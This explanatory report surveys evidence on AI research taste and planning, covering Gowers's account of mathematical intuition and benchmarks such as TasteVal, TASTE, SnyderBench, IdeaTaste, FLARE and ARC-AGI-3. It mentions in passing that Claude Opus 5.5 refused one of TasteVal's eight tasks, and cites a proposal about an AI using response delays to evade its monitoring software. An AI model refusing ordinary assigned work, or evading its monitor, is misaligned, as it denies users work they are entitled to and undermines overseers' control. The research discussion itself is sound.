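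Gowers's own explanation starts from two strengths of models. They know a great deal of mathematics, so they are likely to find any solution that uses a fairly standard argument, and they are fast, so they have time for many failed attempts. Together, these strengths give models an advantage on problems where the best method is to try many ideas, none of them especially new, until one works. People would keep an advantage on problems where the solution comes from digging deeper until a surprising argument emerges.

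Some ways of finding examples suit the first style. A mathematician can run through a stock of standard examples, or pick an object at random and show that most such objects work. Other ways require judging whether the work is going well. A mathematician can leave the object unspecified, start proving that it works, and learn from the proof what properties it must have. Or they can start with a guess that is certain to be wrong, find the fault and repair it. Someone using these methods who cannot tell a promising partial result from a useless one will not know which direction to pursue.

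Gowers calls that sense a "nose". Mathematicians use it to prune the search tree, the branching set of all lines of argument they could follow. In Gowers's experience, ChatGPT's GPT-5.6 Pro did not quite have it. The model suggested approaches that sounded promising until one thought about them carefully. It often ended by reporting that it had reduced the question to a narrower one. These reports were encouraging at first, but not after five of them had led to no obvious progress.

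To see how much good intuition could help in finding a proof, suppose each step offers 20 plausible moves and someone with that intuition can narrow them to 3.

| Moves considered at each step | Paths over 6 steps | Paths over 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64 million | about 4 × 10^15 |
| 3 | 729 | 531,441 |

A computer that checked a million paths a second would finish the 64 million in about a minute. It would need about 130 years for the 12-step tree, but only half a second for the pruned version. Speed can therefore make up for a poor sense of which paths are promising when a problem is short, but not when it is long. This is why Gowers expects any lasting human advantage to lie in problems whose search tree is both deep and heavily branched.

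This table leaves out the risk that pruning discards the right move. If the three moves a mathematician keeps at each step include the right one 90% of the time, the mathematician keeps the right path through all 12 steps only 28% of the time. Whole communities can prune badly too, as they did on Erdős problem 1196, where everyone had made the same first move. A model that does not share such a habit can find the approaches they discarded.

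A deep tree can also be searched without a sense of which paths are promising, if the search can be split into stages. If a checker can confirm that the first six steps are right, the searcher faces two trees of 64 million paths each instead of one with 4 × 10^15. A lemma, an intermediate result that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem, can provide this kind of check. But a proof assistant will certify a true lemma even if it doesn't help prove the theorem. GPT-5.6 Pro's repeated reductions may have been correct but unhelpful in this way.

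Gowers gave two reasons why models might be slow to develop a sense of which approaches are promising. Published proofs are tidied up, so they leave out the false starts that could teach a reader to recognize an unpromising direction. And a model that can use brute force has little need to rule out approaches early. Neither reason is conclusive, and Gowers thought models might well match people within a year or two. People also learn to do research mostly by doing it rather than from published proofs, and reinforcement learning gives models similar practice.

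### What happened after August

The pattern that prompted Gowers's question did not last. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%, and most of the release consists of general proofs. The greatest successes now include general theorems, above all the Riemann hypothesis.

This undercuts Gowers's observation that the models' strongest results were mostly examples and counterexamples. That was true of a few famous cases in the summer, but it may have been an accident of which problems were solved first. The explanation that the models succeed through wide knowledge and many attempts still stands, because Gowers never attributed their successes to a talent for counterexamples. But one of the facts it was meant to explain no longer holds, so the evidence for it now has to come from how the models' proofs work.

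Some of that evidence is favourable. Roman Sauer, a mathematician, has a trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding this trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The paper on the zeta function presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Both cases seem to draw on wide knowledge. But Sauer also called the solutions "deeply creative", and noted that human mathematicians rely on a few tricks too.

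Another mathematician, whose open problem an AI system had resolved, found the proof so hard to follow that proving the result from scratch seemed easier. *Even more on AI and math* compares the proof to the work of someone who kept going long after most people would have decided it was getting too complicated and looked for something simpler. A proof would look roughly like this if its author had no need to abandon complicated approaches.

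The average October result, however, used too few tokens for the model to have tried everything. Even 20 million tokens, the top of the estimated range, would allow less than a third of a token for each of the 64 million paths in the six-step tree. The model would still have fallen far short if each step had many fewer than 20 branches. It must have dismissed most possibilities without writing them down, which is a form of pruning. So models and people differ at most in degree on this point, and the average October result did not come from brute force. Brute force could still explain the Navier–Stokes result.

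Gowers's prediction about deep, heavily branched problems is harder to assess. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is deep, at tens of thousands of pages, but its length is weak evidence of how many tempting wrong turns there were. Alpöge was also working with the models and may have supplied some of the judgement. The roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model did not resolve would be a better test. If Gowers is right, most of them should offer many plausible moves and no way to confirm progress until late. If they were instead the ones that needed the longest proofs, the limit would be how long an argument the model can sustain.

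Gowers also said that a proof would settle the matter if its method were new and surprising but seemed natural in hindsight. The 2016 solution of the cap-set problem had such a method, which was utterly different from anything Gowers had thought of trying. It is hard to tell from existing proofs, because an idea that looks original may come from a paper the reader has never seen.

### Suggesting options and learning from results

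Outside mathematics, a search usually returns noisy results that don't settle which approach is best. For example, a shop might try several advertisements and count how many people click on each. Statisticians call choosing among such options a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to divide the money between exploring (trying machines to learn about them) and exploiting (playing the one that looks best so far).

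Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. To test exploration, they gave models tasks with too many options to try one by one, such as choosing a title for a scientific paper given its abstract. The model suggested a short list, and an ordinary algorithm then tried the suggestions and settled on the best, which worked well. In a similar task with film recommendations, the models' lists did far better than a list built by dividing films into genres.

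In the exploitation tests, a model was given a record of past choices and rewards and had to pick the best next choice. On the simplest version, with five buttons that each give a reward at a fixed rate, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, and GPT-5-mini was perfect. In the harder versions, the reward depended on the situation. In one, the model was told what was in a room and chose among actions such as eating the food or leaving. GPT-5.2 did worse on this version than a linear regression, a standard statistical method that predicts the reward as a weighted sum of the situation's features. The regression was poorly suited to this task, because the true rewards did not follow a weighted sum, and it was right only 70% of the time.

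GPT-5.2 is several generations old and could not run code in these experiments. An agent today could run the regression itself, but that may not be enough, because it also has to identify the task as one that needs a regression. Harris and Slivkins gave the older GPT-4o a code interpreter. It helped a great deal on a numerical task, but in the room puzzle GPT-4o did worse with it than with any other aid they tried.

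## Can models judge which direction is worth taking?

"Research taste" can mean two different judgements: which problem to work on, and which experiment to run next once the problem is fixed. A biologist might choose to study why honeybee colonies die out instead of how bees navigate, and then have to decide whether to test a pesticide or count parasites first. *TastyBench*, a forum post from December 2025, calls the choice of experiments "tactical taste". The "nose" that Gowers found lacking in ChatGPT is tactical taste, because somebody else had picked the problems.

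The evidence on how well models choose experiments is better than the evidence on how well they choose research problems. Experiments often produce results within hours, so a test can score a model's choices by those results. It can take years to learn whether a problem was worth pursuing, so most tests of problem choice compare the model's preferences with those of researchers, who often disagree with one another.

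### Choosing the next experiment

Most tests of AI research agents test judgement and coding together, so a model with good ideas can fail because it writes bad code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits the work between two models. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. A monitor checks that the Researcher's descriptions leave no research decisions to the Coder.

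The eight tasks are secret, to keep them out of training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published the instructions for a task they did not use. The Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens of text from a pool of about 5 billion, in nine languages, to train a small language model that predicts text well in all nine. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and much of it is cookie notices and spam. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share with no filtering, to provide a baseline. The Researcher then has to decide what to try next, such as stricter filtering or less repetition of the Zulu text.

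Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. After every experiment the Researcher sees its score on a practice set, and the final score comes from a hidden test set. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts were paid to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours, then worked with the same Coder and budget as the models. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The models' scores are averages of six runs per task, so the comparison is between a model's average run and the best human attempt.

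The main measure is the compute multiplier:

computing hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing hours the model needs to reach the same score.

Two runs rarely end on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the weaker run's final score, counting the weaker run's time as the full 40 hours. The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's. If the expert finishes on 1.0 and the model first reached 1.0 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the model finishes on 0.6 and the expert passed 0.6 after 10 hours, it is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

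Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, which corresponds to matching the expert's final score in about 17 hours instead of 40. For the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the multiplier against Claude Opus 5.0 and convert it. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or from about 35 hours down to 9. It is wide because there are so few tasks and their multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes the result. On the same seven tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68, with an interval that includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts. Opus 5.5 cost $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

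How fast models are improving depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that. The performance multiplier, which is based on final scores, regardless of how long they took to reach, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. At these rates, the compute multiplier grows about 16-fold in a year and the performance multiplier about 1.8-fold.

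Both can be true because research tends to have diminishing returns. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.95 after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours to reach 1.0. A model that scores about 5% higher than the expert at every point would reach 1.0 in half the time. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its performance multiplier is only 1.05. A laboratory that is short of chips should care about the compute multiplier, while someone who wants the best possible solution should care about the performance multiplier.

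### When a score guides the search

One objection to TasteVal is that it tests how well models raise a score. Every task provides a quick, reliable score, which most research lacks. A Researcher that sees a score after every experiment needs less direction-setting, because it can make a lot of progress by trying standard techniques and keeping those that help.

Jaffe and Sherburn's analysis partly supports this. They had a model sort 540 of the submissions by originality. It classed a submission as "tuned" if it followed an existing recipe, "composed" if it put known parts together in a new way, "modified" if it changed the structure of one of the parts, and "invented" if some part was new to the literature. It classed none of the 540 as invented, nor any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. But none of the experts' submissions were invented either, with 20% tuned, 72% composed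 and 8% modified. Most submissions from model runs with a multiplier of 0.5 or more were also composed. So Opus 5.5 did not beat the experts just by adjusting settings while they had original ideas. A budget of 40 hours and a visible score probably push people towards recombining known methods too.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested foresight directly. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, with the scores of earlier experiments from the same run, and asked them to predict the next score. The best models' errors were about halfway between the errors from simply guessing that the score would not change and the smallest errors possible given the randomness of training. Errors have been shrinking slowly since 2023, and on the current trend models would not get 90% of the way from the first to the second until 2030. Better foresight therefore probably explains little of the recent jump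 in the compute multiplier, and models may have improved more at responding to results than at predicting them.

Models still misread some results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores vary when only the random starting point changes, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this objection most directly on four tasks, where they removed the practice set and the scores. The Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither fall is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had kept their scores, so the lower multipliers understate how well the models would compare with people under equal conditions. Both models compensated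 in part by building their own test sets, and Opus 5.0 often did this by guessing what the hidden data looked like and finding public data to match.

Two other results are consistent with this. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that propose and run experiments on an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers. Wen and colleagues call the problem well specified, and want to hand such work to agents so that people have time for vaguer and riskier projects. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports a comparison by Anthropic using real research sessions. The next step proposed by Claude Opus 4.7 was judged better than the researcher's own in 50% of cases, and the figure for Claude Mythos was 60%. This evidence is second-hand and relies on opinions of the steps, whereas TasteVal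 measures results. But it comes from ordinary research, which is closer to what people want models for.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can tell a good AI safety proposal from a poor one. A typical proposal is to study whether an AI system could use clues such as response delays to get past the software that monitors it. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to say which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred.

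The hard part was finding pairs of proposals on which researchers agree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. At first they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred choice on those pairs 77% of the time.

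Fable 5 did best of the models, at 60%, and the weakest got 41%. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about ten points, so Fable 5 was the only model distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are newer than every model tested.

The 77% is also approximate. Often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where the same person had scored both, agreement was 83%. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their answers, while the models could not. Baig and colleagues confirmed this, but thought it fairer to give models more time to reason. With more reasoning, Fable 5 did improve, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. The objection still affects how to read the gap,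 because the 77% describes researchers who had talked the proposals over. Nobody measured how well a researcher would do reading these 92 pairs alone for the first time. The 53% can't be used as an estimate of that, because it includes many close calls that the final test leaves out.

Some of the models' errors would be errors even if the researchers' preferences were wrong. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they were told not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question,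 models improved by 17 points on those pairs. A good part of the gap may therefore come from following instructions too literally, which should be easier to fix than a lack of judgement.

### Good designs for less interesting questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) scored research proposals separately on the question and on the way of answering it, in a test they call SnyderBench. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, which together produced more than 260 usable proposals. Hall and Myers compared these with highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, which they condensed to the same form. The models saw summaries of 22 of those papers as examples of good taste.

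Doctoral candidates and AI models compared a proposal with a Snyder paper without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly. They also judged which study would teach more about something important, assuming nobody yet knew the answer.

The models' research designs now beat those in Snyder's papers. GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time. It tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, but such states may differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show whether the policy made the difference. The 2026 models look for natural experiments, in which chance or an accident of the rules determines which group each case falls into, as when a handful of votes decides an election. GPT-6.2 Astra's designs won 93% of the time, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

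On the value of the question, no OpenAI model beat Snyder's papers half the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some of the company's cheaper models. Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat the papers, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did not.

The comparison of questions is harder for a model than the comparison of study designs. Many of the papers are decades old, and methods have improved since. Snyder also had to carry out the studies with data that existed, while a model only had to describe a convincing study. But the papers' questions come from the most cited work of one of the field's best scholars, so a model could lose most of the comparisons of questions and still ask better ones than the average political scientist.

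A more basic difficulty is that the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in political science is something a model could aim at, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. Disagreement among graders makes their verdicts very noisy, which pulls every model's score towards 50% and makes it hard to say how large the models' weakness is. The noise also makes Fable 5.1's win less impressive, since one of 19 models might come out ahead by luck.

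### Predicting what researchers will do next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) at first assessed AI-written research proposals against what researchers went on to publish, instead of using graders. They collected the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had AI agents write proposals from it. Then they compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026. The study covered six models, more than 90,000 proposals and between 1,136 and 5,188 papers per area.

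The comparison measures how far a proposal and a paper cite the same earlier work and whether they share an idea. A separate model judges whether they share an idea by breaking each abstract into parts such as problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Rare matches count more than common ones. Even two human papers seldom match on most of these parts, so the baseline is how well the 2026 papers match one another. The agents reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas.

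Generating more proposals did not help much. Zhong and colleagues increased the number up to 17-fold, until there were as many proposals as papers, but the scores levelled off well below the human level. Giving agents a topic, with or without one another's proposals, widened the range of work they cited but brought them little closer to what people published. Giving them a map of the area generally did not widen that range or bring them closer to what people published.

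An AI proposal can differ from a published paper's solution without being obviously worse. Some language models consist of many specialised parts called experts, only a few of which work on any given word, and fetching them from slow memory takes time. A 2026 paper retrained the part that chooses among the experts to favour ones already in memory. One AI proposal instead left the model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need next, so they could be fetched early. A second AI proposed the same solution as the paper.

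Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the directions a field is working on but fail to turn them into the right approaches. This is nearly the reverse of what Hall and Myers found, and Zhong's figures only partly support the conclusion. When assigned a topic, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched human papers' approaches at 3% to 10% of the human level, depending on the area, and their problems at 6% to 18%, which is also poor. Zhong and colleagues tested small or inexpensive models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout, while the models that beat Snyder's designs included the best available. IdeaTaste therefore provides little evidence of how Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

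The comparison also favours people, because someone publishing in August 2026 had seen eight months of developments that the agents had not. Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have been trained on some of the papers, but they matched fewer human ideas than the two older models.

### Good choices that people would not make

Any test that rewards agreement with researchers may lower a model's score for a correct judgment when the researchers are mistaken. A test like IdeaTaste would have marked ChatGPT's unusual first move on Erdős problem 1196 as wrong.

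IdeaTaste shows that matching human ideas is not the same as having good ones. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of its six models, matched more human ideas than the other five, but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest.

Zhong and colleagues used those reviewers to find out whether the proposals that matched no paper were overlooked opportunities or just weak. Eleven people scored 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The table gives average scores out of 100.

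| | 2026 papers | Proposals that matched a paper | Proposals that matched none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 63 | 59 | 58 |
| Contribution | 54 | 45 | 45 |
| Soundness | 50 | 41 | 36 |
| Feasibility | 75 | 66 | 61 |
| Expected success | 71 | 54 | 47 |
| Overall rating | 49 | 39 | 38 |

Zhong and colleagues read this as evidence that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions. The reviewers did expect fewer of them to succeed, but with only 48 proposals in each group, the seven-point difference could be chance. They gave the two groups the same rating for contribution and almost the same overall rating. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-written, against 39% of the papers, so the review was not very blind, and some reviewers may have marked down work they thought was AI-written.

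The gap between proposals and papers is firmer, at 20 points for expected success across both groups. It suggests that these models propose ideas that sound reasonable but would not work. This also matters for SnyderBench, because its graders judged how convincing a written design was without finding out whether anyone could carry it out.

So a low matching score is weak evidence of bad judgement, but the review also offers little evidence that these six models identified opportunities people had missed. A better test would be to fund some of the unmatched proposals and look at the results.

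### Learning from journals' decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked whether a model can learn this kind of judgement from a field's past choices. They sorted 19 management journals into four tiers of prestige and took 30 recent articles from each tier, 120 in all. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its question and theory, with no methods, results or names. The model had to identify the article's tier from the pitch, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

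Eleven leading models from March 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 31%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members also found the task hard, scoring 41.6% by majority vote with about three votes per pitch.

Gong and colleagues then fine-tuned some smaller models, training them further on 4,479 management pitches labelled with their tiers. The best, Qwen3-4B, scored 59.2%. It is tiny by current standards and took about an hour to train on a single chip. The method also worked in seven other social sciences, where the best fine-tuned model's score ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The models' confidence was higher when they were right, so an editor could rely on the high-confidence predictions and read the other pitches personally.

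A much smaller model did far better than the leading models, so the pitches contained enough information. Lack of reasoning does not explain the leading models' failure either. Longer reasoning did not improve GPT-5.5's results in any of the eight fields, and in management, reinforcement learning with written reasoning worked less well than simply training on the labels. The leading models lacked experience of how journals had decided in thousands of cases. The editors also had no such set of labelled examples to study before they answered, so their 41.6% is not a fair measure of people's limits.

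It is less clear what the small models learned. They may recognise important questions, or they may recognise topics and theories that prestigious journals currently favour. Gong and colleagues argue against the second explanation, partly because different kinds of model learned much the same thing. But different models could all have learned the journals' current preferences. Gong and colleagues treat a journal's tier only as a stand-in for quality.

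Predicting the field's verdict may be good enough for sorting submissions, but it is less suited to choosing what to work on, because a model that learns from past decisions also learns their mistakes. It would probably reject the kind of idea that a whole field has wrongly dismissed.

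## Can models put steps in the right order?

A model that has chosen a good direction still has to work out the steps. A planning problem has four parts: the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the state that each action leads to, and the goal.

### A path that looks better than it is

Suppose a walker at a fork wants to reach a hut across a river before dark. Path A heads almost straight for the hut, and path B bends away from it. The walker scores each path by how directly it heads for the hut, gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, and takes A. But A ends at the river, where there is no bridge, and by then it is too late to go back. Path B leads to a bridge, with the hut just beyond it. The scores measured direction accurately but did not account for what lay further along each path.

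The walker could instead keep the two best routes at each step and add up their scores as they get longer. Computer scientists call this beam search. After the first step, the two routes are A and B. Path A then splits into upstream and downstream paths, so there are three routes to compare.

| Route | First step | Second step | Total | Reaches the hut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then upstream | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | No |
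| A, then downstream | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | No |
| B, then the bridge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes |

The two routes with the highest totals both go through A, so the walker drops B, the only route that works. Keeping three routes would retain B here, but not if A had split into three equally attractive paths.

A walker with a map can follow each route to its end before setting out. Both routes through A stop at the river, so B is the better choice despite its lower score. But if the map ends before the river, A still looks better.

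### What happens when agents choose one step at a time

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of these points in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. First, suppose a rule scores actions by how good they look now and prefers action A to action B. Then for any reward M, however large, there is a problem in which following the rule earns 0 while the best plan earns at least M. The score does not depend on what comes later, so one can put no reward after A and a reward of M after B. Second, however many candidates a beam search keeps, there is a problem in which it drops the best route after the first step. Third, in some problems, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best plan, while every rule based on immediate scores earns nothing.

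These results are about the worst case, so they don't measure how often real problems contain such traps. They also apply to a language model only if it chooses each action by how good that action looks at the moment, which is how Wang and colleagues assume step-by-step reasoning works. The theorem does not cover a model that writes "path A ends at the river, so take B" before it moves, because that model has looked ahead.

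The experiments used questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts. For example, to find the language spoken in a film director's home country, an agent would go from the film to the director, then to the country, then to the language. Each question came with a piece of the database that was certain to contain a route to the answer, so a missing fact could not cause a failure.

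Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the next link, including their own method, FLARE. FLARE has the model propose a short list of actions and simulates where each could lead, normally three steps ahead. The model then compares the simulated paths as wholes, and FLARE passes each path's score back to its first action. The agent takes only the best first action, then plans again from its new position. The table gives the share of correct answers on the hardest of three question sets, averaged over four models and two kinds of agent. Its other figures combine several sets.

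| Way of choosing | Correct answers | Took a trap at the first step | Recovered after a first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short look ahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The first step mattered most. When Wang and colleagues forced the agents to take a correct first step, the differences between the strategies disappeared, and when they forced the agents into a trap, every strategy failed. In five of six comparisons, the small model LLaMA 8B did better with FLARE than the much larger GPT-4o did when it worked one step at a time.

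This is good evidence that looking ahead helps models like the four tested, two versions of LLaMA and two of GPT-4o. But all four predate the training that teaches models to reason at length before they act, and one of the paper's results suggests that such training matters. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, an agent that chose one step at a time succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A model that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE. So the title's claim that reasoning fails to plan is too broad. It applies to reasoning that only rates the next step, and models can learn to do more than that.

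### Looking ahead without writing it down

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested how far ahead a model can look when it has to answer immediately. The test uses maps in which several branches of equal length lead out from one starting point. The model gets the links in random order, such as K–R, A–M, R–T, M–D, A–K and D–P, and has to name the first stop on the way from A to T. The links out of A don't show which branch leads to T, but tracing the route back from T to R and from R to K shows that the first stop is K. Longer branches need more tracing, so the branch length sets the exact depth of planning required.

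A tiny model that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch managed three steps. GPT-4o managed four without examples or extra training, and five after training on the task. The open model Qwen3-32B also reached five after training. With its written reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 reached five without examples and seven with them. The standard was lenient, because a depth counted if the model did detectably better than guessing with any one number of branches.

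The models were limited by the length of the route, not the size of the map. Without examples, they failed on a map of only 13 points when the route was six steps long, but easily found short routes on bigger maps. Models trained on six-step, seven-step or eight-step routes never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step routes could then manage some routes of up to eight steps. This suggests that carrying out the method is easier for a model than discovering it when the only feedback is whether the final answer was right.

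When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out each step of the tracing, the models solved twenty-step routes, the longest in the study, after only 20 rounds of adjustment. The ceiling therefore applies to what a model can work out without writing out the steps. It is only weak evidence of how well GPT-5.4 plans in normal use, when it can write as much as it needs. Xu and colleagues consider the ceiling good for safety, because an overseer can read a plan that a model has to write down.

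### The dispute over long written plans

Researchers were testing language models on planning well before these studies. PlanBench, a test suite from 2022, used problems from classical planning, the branch of computer science that studies how to find sequences of actions. A standard example is Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can score respectably on Blocksworld by using simple rules of thumb, so a good result does not prove that it looked ahead. Early results on harder puzzles were poor. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, solved 10% to 12% of puzzles in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

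The best-known criticism of models' planning abilities came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Information Age's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds*. Models that wrote out their reasoning did worse than ordinary models on easy puzzles and better on those of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed completely on the hardest puzzles.

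One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 127 for 7 discs and 255 for 8. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the scientist Gary Marcus noted that Claude solved fewer than 80% of the 7-disc puzzles and almost none with 8 discs. Giving the models the algorithm did not help. Marcus considered the result devastating but conceded that many people also fail with 8 discs. The reply was that a computer should be more reliable than a person at long, tedious procedures.

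*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published the same month, argues that the length of a solution measures its difficulty poorly. Hanoi takes far more moves than stacking blocks, but a simple rule determines each one, while stacking blocks involves many choices at each move. The reply also describes a test in which models had to write a program to solve the 15-disc puzzle instead of listing its 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

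In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. The flaw here was worse, because some of the larger versions have no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the collapse on this puzzle began at sizes smaller than the disputed ones. They also supplied the algorithm for a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and again saw no meaningful improvement.

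Neither side's Tower of Hanoi test reveals much about planning. Listing the moves means following a rule for a long time, and writing the program may only require recall, because it is a standard textbook exercise that models have seen many times. The failures do show that the models of 2025 could know a procedure and still be unable to carry it out move by move. River Crossing is closer to real planning because the player has to choose who crosses. If the models failed on small, solvable versions, as Shojaee and colleagues maintain, that part of the finding still holds.

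Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, simplified the problem further. In their version of Sokoban, the player stands at one end of a straight corridor, the goal is at the other end and a single box lies between them. The solution is to keep moving in the same direction. Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on corridors from 5 to 100 squares long. Accuracy fell once the solution needed more than 25 to 30 moves.

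The test mainly measures counting, as Monti and colleagues partly acknowledge, although they interpret the result as a limit on planning ahead. It involves hardly any planning because each state has only one sensible action. The models had to work out the length of the corridor from a row of identical symbols, and a small chance of miscounting at each square adds up. On long corridors, they often repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. All three models were small or old by late 2026. The result is a reason for caution about long, monotonous sequences, but it doesn't show that current models choose the wrong order.

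### Learning solutions without learning the puzzle

A model can also produce well-ordered steps by imitating plans from another source. The journalist Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, demonstrates this with the 15 puzzle, a grid of numbered tiles with one empty square. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch, solely on a million solutions. Each training example listed the tiles of a scrambled board, followed by the moves a conventional program used to solve it.

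The model solved 99.9% of new boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 boards, it played exactly the moves the program would have played. It cannot have memorised these boards, since there are more than ten trillion possible arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

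The training data caused this. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. Every solution passed through nearly finished boards at the end, but the model almost never saw one written out as a starting position. It had learned to continue a solution from a typical starting position, but not to recognise the goal.

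The result fits Mitchell's argument that success on hard problems is weaker evidence about a model than about a person. But Bhatia's model was trained only on this puzzle and wrote out no reasoning. Tests with unfamiliar problems are needed to show whether a leading model has the same weakness.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the human baseline

The best available test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goals. At each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions. The player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then find a way to win.

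The score measures efficiency by counting the actions on each level. To set the human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The foundation first used the second-best person's result on each level as the baseline. It now uses the median number of actions among people who completed the level, because the original rule rewarded lucky runs, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline.

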